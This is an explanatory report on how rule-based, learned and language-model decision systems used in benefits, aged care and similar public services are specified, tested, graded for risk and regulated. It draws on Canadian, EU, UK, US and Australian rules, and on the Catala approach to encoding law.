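# Specifying, Testing and Checking Rule-Based and Autonomous Decision Systems That Affect People

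## Rules, learned models and autonomy: the terms needed to compare decision systems

A decision system is software whose output settles, or helps settle, how an organisation treats an individual. Benefit agencies, insurers, employers and hospitals use such systems to decide who gets a payment, a treatment, an interview or a debt notice. Some systems apply conditions that people wrote, while others apply a pattern that developers extracted from past cases. In the newest kind, a large language model (a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text) takes in the case and the policy together and gives an answer. An organisation that runs a decision system owes the people it affects some evidence that it works, and the evidence it can offer depends a good deal on the kind of system.

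It is easy to confuse two questions about any such system: how the software arrives at its output, which is a question of technique, and what happens to the output afterwards, which is a question of autonomy. Two systems in use in 2026 show how far apart the answers can be.

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for care in older people's own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels under criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* explains. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a "rules-based algorithm". For ongoing home support, the assessor must accept the assigned level, according to talking points in the Australian Department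 of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model only selects claims for review, and staff decide what happens to them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Australian aged-care system uses an older technique, yet it makes the final decision. In response to questions from The Medical Republic, the Australian department said it was not aware of any AI in aged-care needs assessments. That may be a fair answer about technique, but it doesn't address whether anyone can change an applicant's result.

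### Technique

A rule-based system applies conditions written by people, so the same input always gives the same output. A learned model applies a rule that developers fitted to past cases, and it usually gives a score. In a language-model system, a large language model reads the case and the policy and makes the decision or takes the action.

Rule-based systems and learned models differ in where their rules come from. With a rule-based system, a tester can ask which sentence of the policy each condition implements. With a learned model there is often no such sentence, because the model's formula was fitted to past cases. A learned model that is not being retrained will normally also give the same score to the same input twice, so repeatability alone does not distinguish the two. A language-model system is given the policy text, but no one has written down the steps from the text to the answer,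 and the system may give a different answer if the same case is run again.

Some systems combine written rules with parts derived from data. An Australian official wrote in October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules spell out two layers of the funding calculation but leave out a third, which consists of regression equations (formulas whose weights come from data). These equations cover what the department calls compounding factors, which are complications that make one person's care harder to provide than another's at the same level of functioning. "Rule-based" is still the best single label for the tool, though part of it was derived from data, as a learned model is. A tester who had only the published Rules could not have rebuilt the tool.

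### Autonomy

A system is autonomous when its output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Writers on machine learning often use the word differently. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* describes algorithms that find patterns "autonomously", meaning that no person specifies the form of the model or its key variables. This sense concerns how the model is built, so it can apply even to a model that only gives a number to a clerk, who then decides the case.

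We can distinguish three degrees of autonomy. If a person decides every case and treats the system's output as one consideration among others, the system advises. If the output determines which cases a person looks at, the system selects. If the output takes effect as it stands, the system decides.

Criminal sentencing is the standard example of algorithmic advice. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which a state supreme court let a judge use an algorithmic rating in sentencing because the scores were not the "determinative factor". Such ratings generally come from a formula fitted to the records of earlier offenders, so they are learned models.

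A system can select cases for review using plain written conditions, without machine learning. In October 2026 the DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits against a list of indicators. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives the two indicators that the department has made public: savings above £16,000 for Universal Credit claimants, and an apparent stay abroad of more than four weeks for Pension Credit claimants. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) describes the scheme as still in a test phase and reports that a match prompts further enquiries, with DWP staff making any decision about entitlement.

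| Technique | Advises | Selects | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | – | UK bank checks on accounts that receive benefits | Australian funding levels for ongoing home care |
| Learned model | Risk rating in *State v. Loomis* | UK trial model that picks Universal Credit claims for review | – |
| Language model | Hypothetical: drafts a recommendation for a caseworker | – | Hypothetical: reads a claim and sends out the refusal |

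A dash marks a missing example and not an impossible combination.

The columns overlap. A system that selects cases for people to review also partly decides the cases it doesn't select, because nobody opens those files. If a model ranks a million claims and staff have time to review fifty thousand, the other 950,000 go through because of their ranking. For those claims the system is autonomous in practice, even if the department says that people make the decisions.

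A person can take part in a decision process without making the decision. In the Australian scheme, an assessor conducts the interview and uses clinical judgement to fill in the form, and an assessment delegate formally issues the classification. Coglianese and Lai describe a human as "in the loop" when the system identifies options and a human chooses among them. By that definition, no human is in the loop for the Australian funding level, because neither the assessor nor the delegate may choose a different one. The assessor can still recommend residential care or a short-term programme instead, so autonomy is a property of a particular decision rather than of a piece of software as a whole.

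### An invented benefit, and what it means to check it

Real schemes run to hundreds of pages, so a small invented one will carry most of the examples from here on. A household qualifies for a monthly benefit if its monthly income is below 1,500. A household at or above that figure still qualifies if it has a disabled member, unless that member lives in state-funded residential care. The agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. In symbols:

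qualifies = (income < 1,500) OR (disabled member AND NOT in state-funded residential care)

A household with no disabled member qualifies on an income of 1,499 but not on 1,500. A household on 2,200 with a disabled daughter at home qualifies, but it stops qualifying if she moves into state-funded residential care. Hasty readers and programmers tend to get the next case wrong. If the daughter is in care and the household's income is 1,400, the household still qualifies, because the exception about residential care limits only the disability route, which this household does not need.

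A specification is a statement of what a system must do, and people test the system against it. Here it would consist of the rule above and the details the rule leaves open, such as what counts as income and the date on which the agency measures it. Verification means checking that the system does what its specification requires. If a programmer typed "at or below 1,500" where the specification has "below 1,500", the system would pay households with incomes of exactly 1,500 that should get nothing. A single test case at that figure would reveal the error.

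Validation means checking that the specification itself is lawful, complete and suited to the people it affects. Suppose the specification for a benefit counts all pay received in a calendar month. A cleaner who earns 1,200 every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so one month has two. In that month her income is 2,400 and the benefit stops, though her average over the year is 1,300 a month. Verification will not find this problem, because the program matches the specification. Someone has to notice that some people are paid every four weeks, and ask whether the legislators meant to stop their benefit once a year.

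The specification for a learned model states what the model must predict, on which data, and how often it may be wrong. It cannot be a list of conditions, because a model is learned when nobody has such a list. Coglianese and Lai argue that machine-learning algorithms work only if someone states their goal with mathematical precision, and that this precision could make an automated administration more accountable than a human one. Their argument holds for verification, because a tester can measure a model against a precise goal. It is much weaker for validation, because a precise goal may not be the intended one. For example, "predict which claims a reviewer will find to contain an error" is precise, but it is a different goal from "predict which claims contain an error" if reviewers miss errors or look harder at some claimants than at others.

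### Two kinds of error

A decision system can wrongly refuse or penalise a person, or wrongly pay or approve one. Describing these errors in plain words is safer than using the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative", because which error each term refers to depends on whether "positive" means entitled or suspicious.

A single accuracy figure does not show how many errors are wrongful refusals and how many are wrongful payments. Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 yearly decisions concern households that qualify. One version of the software wrongly refuses 900 of them and pays 100 households that do not qualify. Another wrongly refuses 100 and wrongly pays 900. Both are right 99 per cent of the time. But the figure that matters to a family that lives on the benefit is the share of entitled households refused, which is about 1.3 per cent for the first version and about 0.14 per cent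 for the second.

Wrongful payments can hurt claimants as well as the treasury. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the Department for Work and Pensions defends its bank checks partly on the ground that catching wrong payments early keeps claimants out of avoidable debt. The department has an interest in making this argument, but overpayments can create debt, since a household that the agency overpays for two years may get a bill for two years of overpayments.

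Where the decision is an amount, an error also has a size. The Australian levels run from 10,731 dollars a year to 78,106, and a placement one level too high or too low means a difference of roughly 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. In a selecting system the wrongly chosen person loses no money at first but does have to go through an investigation. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the DWP's approach, puts the share of Universal Credit reviews that find a payment error at 21 per cent, as IBTimes UK reports. About four reviews in five, then, fall on people whose payments were in order so far as the reviewer could tell. (The figure describes the review programme and not the model now on trial.)

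### Where the right answer comes from

To count errors of either kind, testers must compare the system's output with the right answer. The source of that answer is called a test oracle, and it can be a second program, an expert or a later outcome. The quality of the available oracle affects testing more than almost anything else about a system.

The invented benefit is a bounded system, meaning one with a narrow task, listed inputs and an agreed test of a right answer. Anyone who has the rule and the three facts it needs about a household can work out the answer before running the software, even if the household has never applied or does not exist. A second programmer can therefore write the rule independently, run both versions on a million made-up households and examine every disagreement. The oracle cannot supply the facts, so if a household misreports its income, both programs will give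 the same wrong result.

The correct answer to a prediction becomes known late, and often only for some cases. Whether a Universal Credit claim contains an error becomes known when somebody reviews it, so a model that selects claims for review also determines which cases can be used to measure its performance. Even then, the oracle may not be independent of the model. The Department for Work and Pensions told a parliamentary committee that another of its models, which screens requests for advance payments, had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years that an agent then reviewed and rejected. The agent's decision is the only "right answer" in that count, and an agent who knows that the model flagged a request may be more willing to reject it.

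Acting on a prediction sometimes makes it impossible to tell from the outcome whether the prediction was right. The DWP also has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. Suppose the model flags a case, a caseworker calls, and the payments continue. The call may have saved the arrangement, or the arrangement may never have been in danger and the flag was wrong. The family's file can't show which, and finding out requires a comparison with similar cases in which nobody called.

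Judgements, such as how much care an 84-year-old with early dementia and a frail husband needs, are even harder to test, because waiting does not reveal the right answer. According to the Hindustan Times article, a proper test would assess a large number of people, record the care they need, and then find out whether the services they received led to good results. The article argues that no public evidence shows anyone doing this for the Australian tool, and that the designers instead had experts score how much support a given set of answers called for. But experts disagree with one another. Coglianese and Lai point to American disability benefits, where results differ markedly from one official to the next. If two good assessors would put the same person on the same level only 80 times in 100, a tool that matches one of them 80 times in 100 may be as good as the other, and testing it against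 that assessor's answers cannot show whether it is better.

This makes the Australian tool an awkward but useful case. It mostly uses rules, and a second program with the full formula could check every funding level it assigns. In the department's view, the law also settles what the right answer is, because the criteria allow no ongoing level other than the one the tool produces. On that reading, the tool is as bounded as the invented benefit. But the applicant wants to know whether the level will keep her safe at home, and the oracle for that question is a panel of experts who may disagree. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the tool in October 2026 but did not test whether its results were clinically correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published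 information about the algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether it was enough for outside experts to do the easier check of reproducing an assessment result.

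## Deciding how much testing and oversight a system needs

An organisation has to decide early how much checking each system needs, because the answer affects the budget, the launch date and the number of staff who will read cases. Writing a second program to check the Australian aged-care tool would cost money, and a library would not pay for the same check on its overdue-book reminders. The usual method is to give each system a stakes level, a grade for how badly, how widely and how irreversibly its errors hurt people, and to attach a list of duties to each grade.

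### What makes an error serious

Severity is the harm that one wrong decision does to one person, and it depends on that person's circumstances. A household with savings can get through a month without the invented benefit, but one that is already behind with the rent may lose its home. Many people who claim benefits have no savings, so an estimate of harm based on the average citizen will be too low.

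An error in software can also affect more people than a caseworker's error. A caseworker who misreads the exception about residential care gets her own cases wrong, but her colleagues may still read it correctly. A program with the same error gets every such case wrong from the day it goes live until somebody notices.

A grading scheme has to account for the harm to the worst-hit person as well as the total harm, calculated by multiplying severity by the number of people affected. Suppose one fault delays the benefit by a day for 5,000 households, and another cuts off 50 households for 100 days each. Both add up to 5,000 household-days without money, but hardly anyone would call them equally bad, since most families can manage for a day and few can manage for 100.

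How much testing and oversight a system needs also depends on whether the harm it causes can be undone. An agency can pay arrears to a household it wrongly refused, but it cannot restore a tenancy that ended in the meantime. Even the arrears depend on somebody finding the error. If the household believes the refusal was correct, the error is unlikely to be corrected, even though the law allows it.

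Errors that harm the person tend to last longer than errors that harm the agency. An agency usually has auditors looking for money it should not have paid, but a household that wrongly gets nothing has to discover the mistake itself. The agency therefore needs to look for errors that harm people.

None of this shows that people should decide instead of software. Coglianese argues that the realistic alternative to a digital algorithm is a human one, with its own fatigue, bias and opacity. A high grade is a reason to demand more evidence about a system, including evidence of how well the staff it would replace do the job now.

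### How Canada turns stakes into a score

Canada's federal government has put this kind of reasoning into a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official responsible for a programme to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a decision system goes into use. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (the measures a department takes to manage the risk). The risk questions carry 169 points in all:

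| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The department's score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. A system that scores 25 per cent or below is at Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high), and 76 or above is Level IV (very high).

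A department that earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80 per cent) has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent. With fewer points, it gets no reduction. For example, a system with a risk score of 96 (57 per cent) is at Level III, but the reduction brings its score down to 81.6 (48 per cent), which is Level II. Every raw score between 87 and 99 drops from Level III to Level II in this way.

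That drop matters because the directive requires a person to make the final decision from Level III upward. Good consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards can exempt a department from this requirement, even though consultation and privacy safeguards do not reduce the harm caused by a wrongful refusal.

The weights also mean, oddly, that severity alone cannot take a system to Level III. The questions on the decision and its impact are worth 60 points in total. A system that scored all 60 and nothing elsewhere would reach 36 per cent, well inside Level II, though no real benefit system would score nothing elsewhere. Two systems that do the same harm can get different grades because one department manages its data better.

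Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk. A department that has not found out how long the effects of a wrong decision last gets a lower risk score than one that knows they are long-lasting. Assigning unknown risks the highest score would give departments a reason to investigate.

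The timing of the assessment is more sensible. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design, when the result can still change the plan, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system its developers built. It publishes the final version and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What each level adds

The government amended both the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the draft amendment in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The 2026 guidance on the questionnaire cites subsections that do not match the draft, so at least the numbering changed before adoption. The table is therefore a guide to the structure, not to the exact wording now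 in force.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also points to a published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account of the system, published | Also an individual explanation with every refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
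| Training | How to use and explain the system | As Level I | Also its technical side, and repeated | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

The directive's 2023 text required less than the draft at the lower levels. It required no notice or training at Level I, and no special approval at Level I or II. Its rule on final decisions was the same as the draft's. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) confirms that peer review is compulsory from Level II and that one expert is enough at Levels II and III.

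At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. The 2024 draft added a duty to record complaints and every override (when a person replaces the system's output in a single case) and to use those records to find faults.

The requirements that increase with the level mostly concern who reviews the system and who approves it. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases, even at Level IV. The directive instead relies on the experts, the deputy head and the person making the final decision to stop a system that makes too many errors. If they all accepted it, a system that wrongly refuses one household in ten could meet every requirement in the table.

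### European and American duties

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by purpose rather than by score. It lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants and, for public authorities, granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming essential benefits. The same full set of duties applies to every high-risk system.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops the system or has it developed, as Cutter's *Explain Yourself* points out. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life, use relevant and representative data, and write technical documentation. The provider must also build in automatic logging, give instructions to users, design the system so that people can oversee it, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and security. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to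 follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversight and monitor the results. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private firms must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

The AI Act's oversight requirement is weaker than the Canadian rule for Levels III and IV. Overseers must be able to understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system, but the Act does not generally require a person to decide each case. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid that classification by promising that a person will approve the results. The guidelines also assess connected AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about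 an individual, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting such a product into parts that seem harmless separately.

These duties, originally due on 2 August 2026, do not apply yet. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported a provisional agreement to move them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to slow work on technical standards, including those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Until those standards exist, each provider has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate.

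In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's own chief AI officer can grant waivers.

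The three schemes differ in how much a system must influence a decision before any duty applies. For example, a language model might summarise a claimant's file for a caseworker, who then decides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists this use as covered, because a summary contributes to the decision. Under the American memorandum, someone would have to argue that the summary was a principal basis for the result. Under the European scheme, coverage depends on what the provider says the product is for. The Canadian approach seems right here, since a summary that leaves out a disabled daughter can cause a household to lose its benefit, just as a formula can.

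### Systems that the rules leave out

Under the AI Act, a system counts as AI only if it infers how to produce its outputs. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A plain rule engine can therefore cancel benefits across a whole country without being subject to any of the Act's high-risk duties. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly calls a small set of clear if-then eligibility rules "unlikely to be considered AI".

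Whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies depends instead on autonomy. The article restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whatever technique produced them. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that European law has regulated such decisions since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Cutter calls the article a default prohibition, but it has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A benefit agency will normally rely on the last exception, and the law that authorises its decisions must then contain safeguards for the claimant.

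Organisations might try to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who just clicks "confirm". The Information Commissioner's Office says this does not take a decision outside Article 22, because the human input has to be meaningful. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) likewise interprets "solely automated" as "without meaningful human intervention".

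In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a subtler way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman who was then refused a loan. The agency argued, in effect, that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant would be left without protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would owe her nothing under the article.

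The ruling means that a score can count in law as a decision even if it is officially only advice. How strongly a lender draws on a score is partly a question of fact, which agreement rates alone cannot settle. If loan officers agree with the score 97 times in 100, they may be deferring to it or reaching the same view independently. A lender could find out by hiding the score from officers in a random sample of cases and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

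| Scheme | What brings a system under it | Software that only applies written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | It makes or supports an administrative decision | Covered, unless it applies clear legal criteria without judgement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | It is AI with a listed purpose | Not covered |
| GDPR Article 22 | It decides alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | Covered |
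| US memorandum M-25-21 | It is AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The memorandum governs AI only |

Elsewhere, some rules on automated decisions have tightened and others have loosened. *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Wagner, 2025) describes Californian rules for businesses that cover any computation that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may apply to ordinary automation. Britain has loosened its version of Article 22 of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Wiggin, *Automated Decision-Making*). *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026), a guide to the British rules, warns that an organisation can make automated decisions without using any AI.

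Australia has so far chosen to require disclosure. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies there must include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). In 2026 the government has also been working on a federal framework, and a bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" on disability support. In the ordinary sense of those words, such a determination requires someone to weigh a person's circumstances. A privacy policy would do little to protect disabled people from errors in these determinations, especially since the only test oracle, as in aged care, would be experts who may disagree.

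### Does it make sense to exempt written rules?

There is some reason to make the scope of requirements depend on the technique a system uses. A duty to use representative training data doesn't apply to a program that has no training data. The Information Commissioner's Office also says that a human reviewer should find it relatively easy to spot and correct a mistake in a simple rule-based system, since anyone can read the rules.

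The regulator's point holds for verification but fails for validation. A reviewer who opens the file of the cleaner with two paydays in one month sees an income above the limit and confirms the refusal. The rule is readable but wrong. In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs suspended child benefit for thousands of British families on the basis of incomplete travel records, without relying on a learned model.

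Article 22 of the GDPR covers the rule engines that the AI Act misses, but it mainly gives people safeguards around a decision, such as human intervention and a chance to contest the result. It does not require the technical documentation, accuracy targets or logs that would show whether the software works. A European agency that wants to avoid such requirements has a reason to choose hand-written rules even where a learned model would make fewer mistakes.

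Canada covers both techniques but has a gap of its own. The Government of Canada's scope guide excludes systems that apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation without replacing judgement, such as a minimum age of 18. Without such an exclusion, even simple calculators would need an impact assessment. The gap arises because criteria can look straightforward and still be ambiguous. In the invented benefit, "monthly income" could mean pay received in the month or an average over the year. Choosing between these meanings takes judgement, which brings the system back into scope, but a developer who doesn't notice the ambiguity will believe the system is exempt. Departments that read their own rules least carefully can therefore claim the exemption most easily. A better test would be whether two competent people, each working from the legal text without consulting the other, write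 programs that agree on every case.

Some Canadian systems fall outside the directive for reasons unrelated to the technique they use or the harm they could do. The directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute, and it applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies them.

### Three versions of the invented benefit

The agency in the invented example could use its rule in several ways. Say the benefit pays 200 a month.

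The mildest use is an online guide. A household enters its income and answers questions about disability and care, and a web page tells it whether it is likely to qualify. Because the agency has not decided anything, the guide would get the lowest grade under most schemes or fall outside their scope. But a wrong answer can still stop people from claiming. Suppose 20,000 entitled households use the guide in a year and it wrongly discourages 2 per cent of them, or 400. If half of those give up, 200 households will lose the benefit, and the agency's files will contain no trace of them. The agency can remedy this with little effort by testing the guide around the income limit and the care exception, and by having it invite everyone to apply whatever the answer.

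In the next version, the software approves clear cases and sends all the others to staff. A wrong approval costs the agency 200 a month and costs the household nothing, at least at first. This is a Level I or II system under the directive, which describes Level I effects as brief and reversible and Level II effects as short-term. But the lighter grade is justified only if the agency doesn't later demand the money back, which would turn its own error into the household's debt. An agency that wants this grade should commit to not recovering overpayments caused by its own mistakes.

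The harshest version refuses claims automatically, cancels existing awards and recovers past payments. Suppose the household on 2,200 has its disabled daughter living at home, but a faulty record wrongly lists her as living in state-funded residential care. The household loses 200 a month and receives a bill for 4,800, the total of two years of payments. Effects that are ongoing and hard to reverse belong at Level III, or arguably Level IV if the agency can take the money directly from wages. Under the Canadian directive, a person would have to make the final decision.

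All three versions could run the same line of code. In the European Union, the automatic refusal would serve a purpose on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the Act's high-risk duties would not apply because people wrote the rule. They would apply if the agency replaced the rule with a language model that read the policy. Article 22 of the GDPR would cover the automatic refusal either way.

### Approving by machine and refusing by hand

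The middle version is a common compromise based on a sound idea, that software can approve applications but a person should review a case before anyone is refused. Canada's immigration department uses a system of this kind to sort visitor-visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system can find applicants eligible in routine cases, after which an officer checks matters such as security and criminal record and makes the final decision. Officers assess the other applications in full. The department says that the system does not refuse applications or recommend refusal. The scope guide's list of covered uses includes this sort of triage, based on criteria that a machine defined. A simpler Canadian case is eSINa, which automates the approval and issue of Social Insurance Numbers, according to OECD's *Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-making*.

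Approval-only automation protects people from the worst error, an automatic refusal that nobody has read. It also affects the households whose cases go to staff. Of the agency's 100,000 yearly decisions, 70,000 concern households that qualify. Suppose the software correctly approves 60,000 of them and leaves 40,000 cases for staff. Only 10,000 of those cases concern entitled households, so the share of entitled households among the files a caseworker opens falls from 70% to 25%. Even if she never sees a score, after a few weeks she will expect to refuse, and entitled households will have to overcome that expectation.

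Those 10,000 households will probably not be a random selection, either. Income under 1,500 is easy to confirm from a payslip, whereas the disability route requires evidence of disability and residence. The software will approve the simple low-income claims, while disabled people wait. An agency can partly fix this by mixing some clear approvals back into the caseworkers' queue and publishing waiting times for each route.

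The asymmetry disappears when places are limited. If software awards 450 of a city's 500 subsidised flats, it in effect refuses the families who would have got those 450 under a different ranking. Automation that can only approve deserves a lighter grade when approving one person takes nothing from anyone else.

### When agencies grade themselves

All these schemes leave much of the grading to the party that wants to use or sell the system. In Canada the department fills in the questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's peer-review guide, it also selects its own peer reviewers, who must disclose conflicts of interest. In Europe the provider assesses the intended purpose of its product before selling it. An official facing a launch deadline has a reason to describe a decision as reversible. When the score is near a threshold, one or two answers can affect whether a person has to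 read each refusal.

Enforcement may not correct this. Mabkhout, using the Canadian directive as an example, argues that government directives are not truly legally binding. The directive lets the Treasury Board impose consequences on departments that break it, but this is internal government discipline and gives a claimant no obvious right to sue.

Defenders of self-grading can fairly reply that the department knows its system best and that an outside body would have to rely on the department's account anyway. Canada also makes departments publish their answers, so a claimants' group can check an answer of "reversible" against what happens to people who lose their benefit. The Treasury Board Secretariat proposed more central control, through signed compliance reports from departments, in its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

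Publication is a good way to catch obviously implausible answers. It does little when a department wrongly treats a system as outside the directive, because the department then has nothing to publish. The simplest fix is to have a central body decide the most important answers instead of the department. That body could set a minimum grade for each kind of decision, so that cancelling a subsistence benefit starts at Level III however the department answers the rest of the questionnaire. The European list of high-risk uses already works roughly like this, though only for AI. A department could still argue for a higher grade, but it would need somebody else's agreement to get a lower one.

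## Turning a law or policy into rules a computer can apply

Testing any system requires a specification. For a rule-based system, the specification starts as a law or policy written for people, which someone must make exact enough to program. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how French agencies usually do this. Lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute again. When the programmers find gaps, they spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also write as many test cases as the budget allows.

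This arrangement involves two translations, from statute to specification and from specification to code, and no one person checks both. In the alternative below, a lawyer and a programmer work on the same document.

### From the statute to the program

The team first collects every text that affects the decision: the statute, the regulations and orders made under it, court rulings and the manual that staff follow. It records when each one took effect, because a claim about last March normally falls under the rules in force at that time.

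Next it marks every condition, every exception and every term that the texts leave undefined. Some gaps become apparent only when someone has to program the rule. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home keep some of the gain untaxed if they owned it and lived in it for periods "aggregating 2 years or more" within the last five. Before they could program this rule, Merigoux and colleagues had to determine whether a leap year counts as 366 days and whether the two years of ownership must be the same two years that the person lived there. A regulation fixes a year at 365 days, so two years means 730 days in total, and the periods need not overlap.

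The programmer should not answer such questions alone. A lawyer settles each one and the team records the choice, with the reason and the people it affects. For the invented benefit, part of the record might look like this:

| Question the rule leaves open | Choice | Reason | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is monthly income the pay received that month, or a year's pay divided by 12? | A year's pay divided by 12 | Lawyer's reading of the statute's purpose; ministry to confirm | People paid weekly or every four weeks |
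| A daughter is in care on weekdays and at home at weekends. Does she live in care? | Yes, if she spends most nights there | Definition in another statute | Families who share care with an institution |
| A household has two disabled members, one of them in care. Does it qualify? | Yes | The exception covers only "that member" | Larger households |

The last column matters because a choice that looks technical may decide thousands of people's cases. The record also gives an appeal body a specific choice to overturn. Without it, a claimant who disputes the meaning of "monthly income" first has to discover that somebody chose that meaning.

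The programmer then writes the code beside the text, following each provision with the lines that carry it out, a practice called literate programming. *Catala* (2022), a paper in the bulletin of the French computing society, points out that in the French tax authority's older code, only the original author can tell which article of law a given expression is meant to model. When Parliament amends an article, somebody has to search that code for the lines that depend on it.

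Finally, a lawyer reviews the finished document. Merigoux and colleagues tested a small version of this step with 18 law graduate students who had no programming experience. The students had a short introduction, 10 minutes with the code for the opening of Section 121, and 15 minutes of questions and answers. The researchers had planted an error, replacing a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to". Seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of the seven spotted the error.

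The researchers found this encouraging, given how little training the students had. But five of the seven people willing to certify the code had missed a reversed comparison, which should worry an agency that plans to rely on a lawyer's signature. The students were French and were reading American tax law, so an experienced benefits lawyer should do better. An agency can measure how much better by planting errors in the drafts it sends for review and counting how many the reviewers catch.

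Even perfect review can't settle what the law means. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, notes that the people who encode a statute usually have no authority to decide its meaning. Courts have that authority, and they consider other laws and fundamental rights as well as the statute itself. A court ruling can therefore suddenly make a program wrong even if it encoded the statute faithfully, and the agency has to budget for such changes.

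### Defaults and exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general case and then limit it, sometimes several pages later, whereas programmers usually list the special cases first and finish with a catch-all. Merigoux and colleagues designed a programming language, Catala, that follows the order of the law. They built it on default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless something more specific displaces it. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had argued that a version of this logic that gives some rules priority over others suits statutes best.

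In their notation a default is ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :– consequence⟩, where the e's are exceptions. The program evaluates it as follows:

- If exactly one exception gives an answer, the program takes that answer and ignores the condition.
- If no exception gives an answer and the condition is true, the program takes the consequence. If the condition is false, this default gives no answer.
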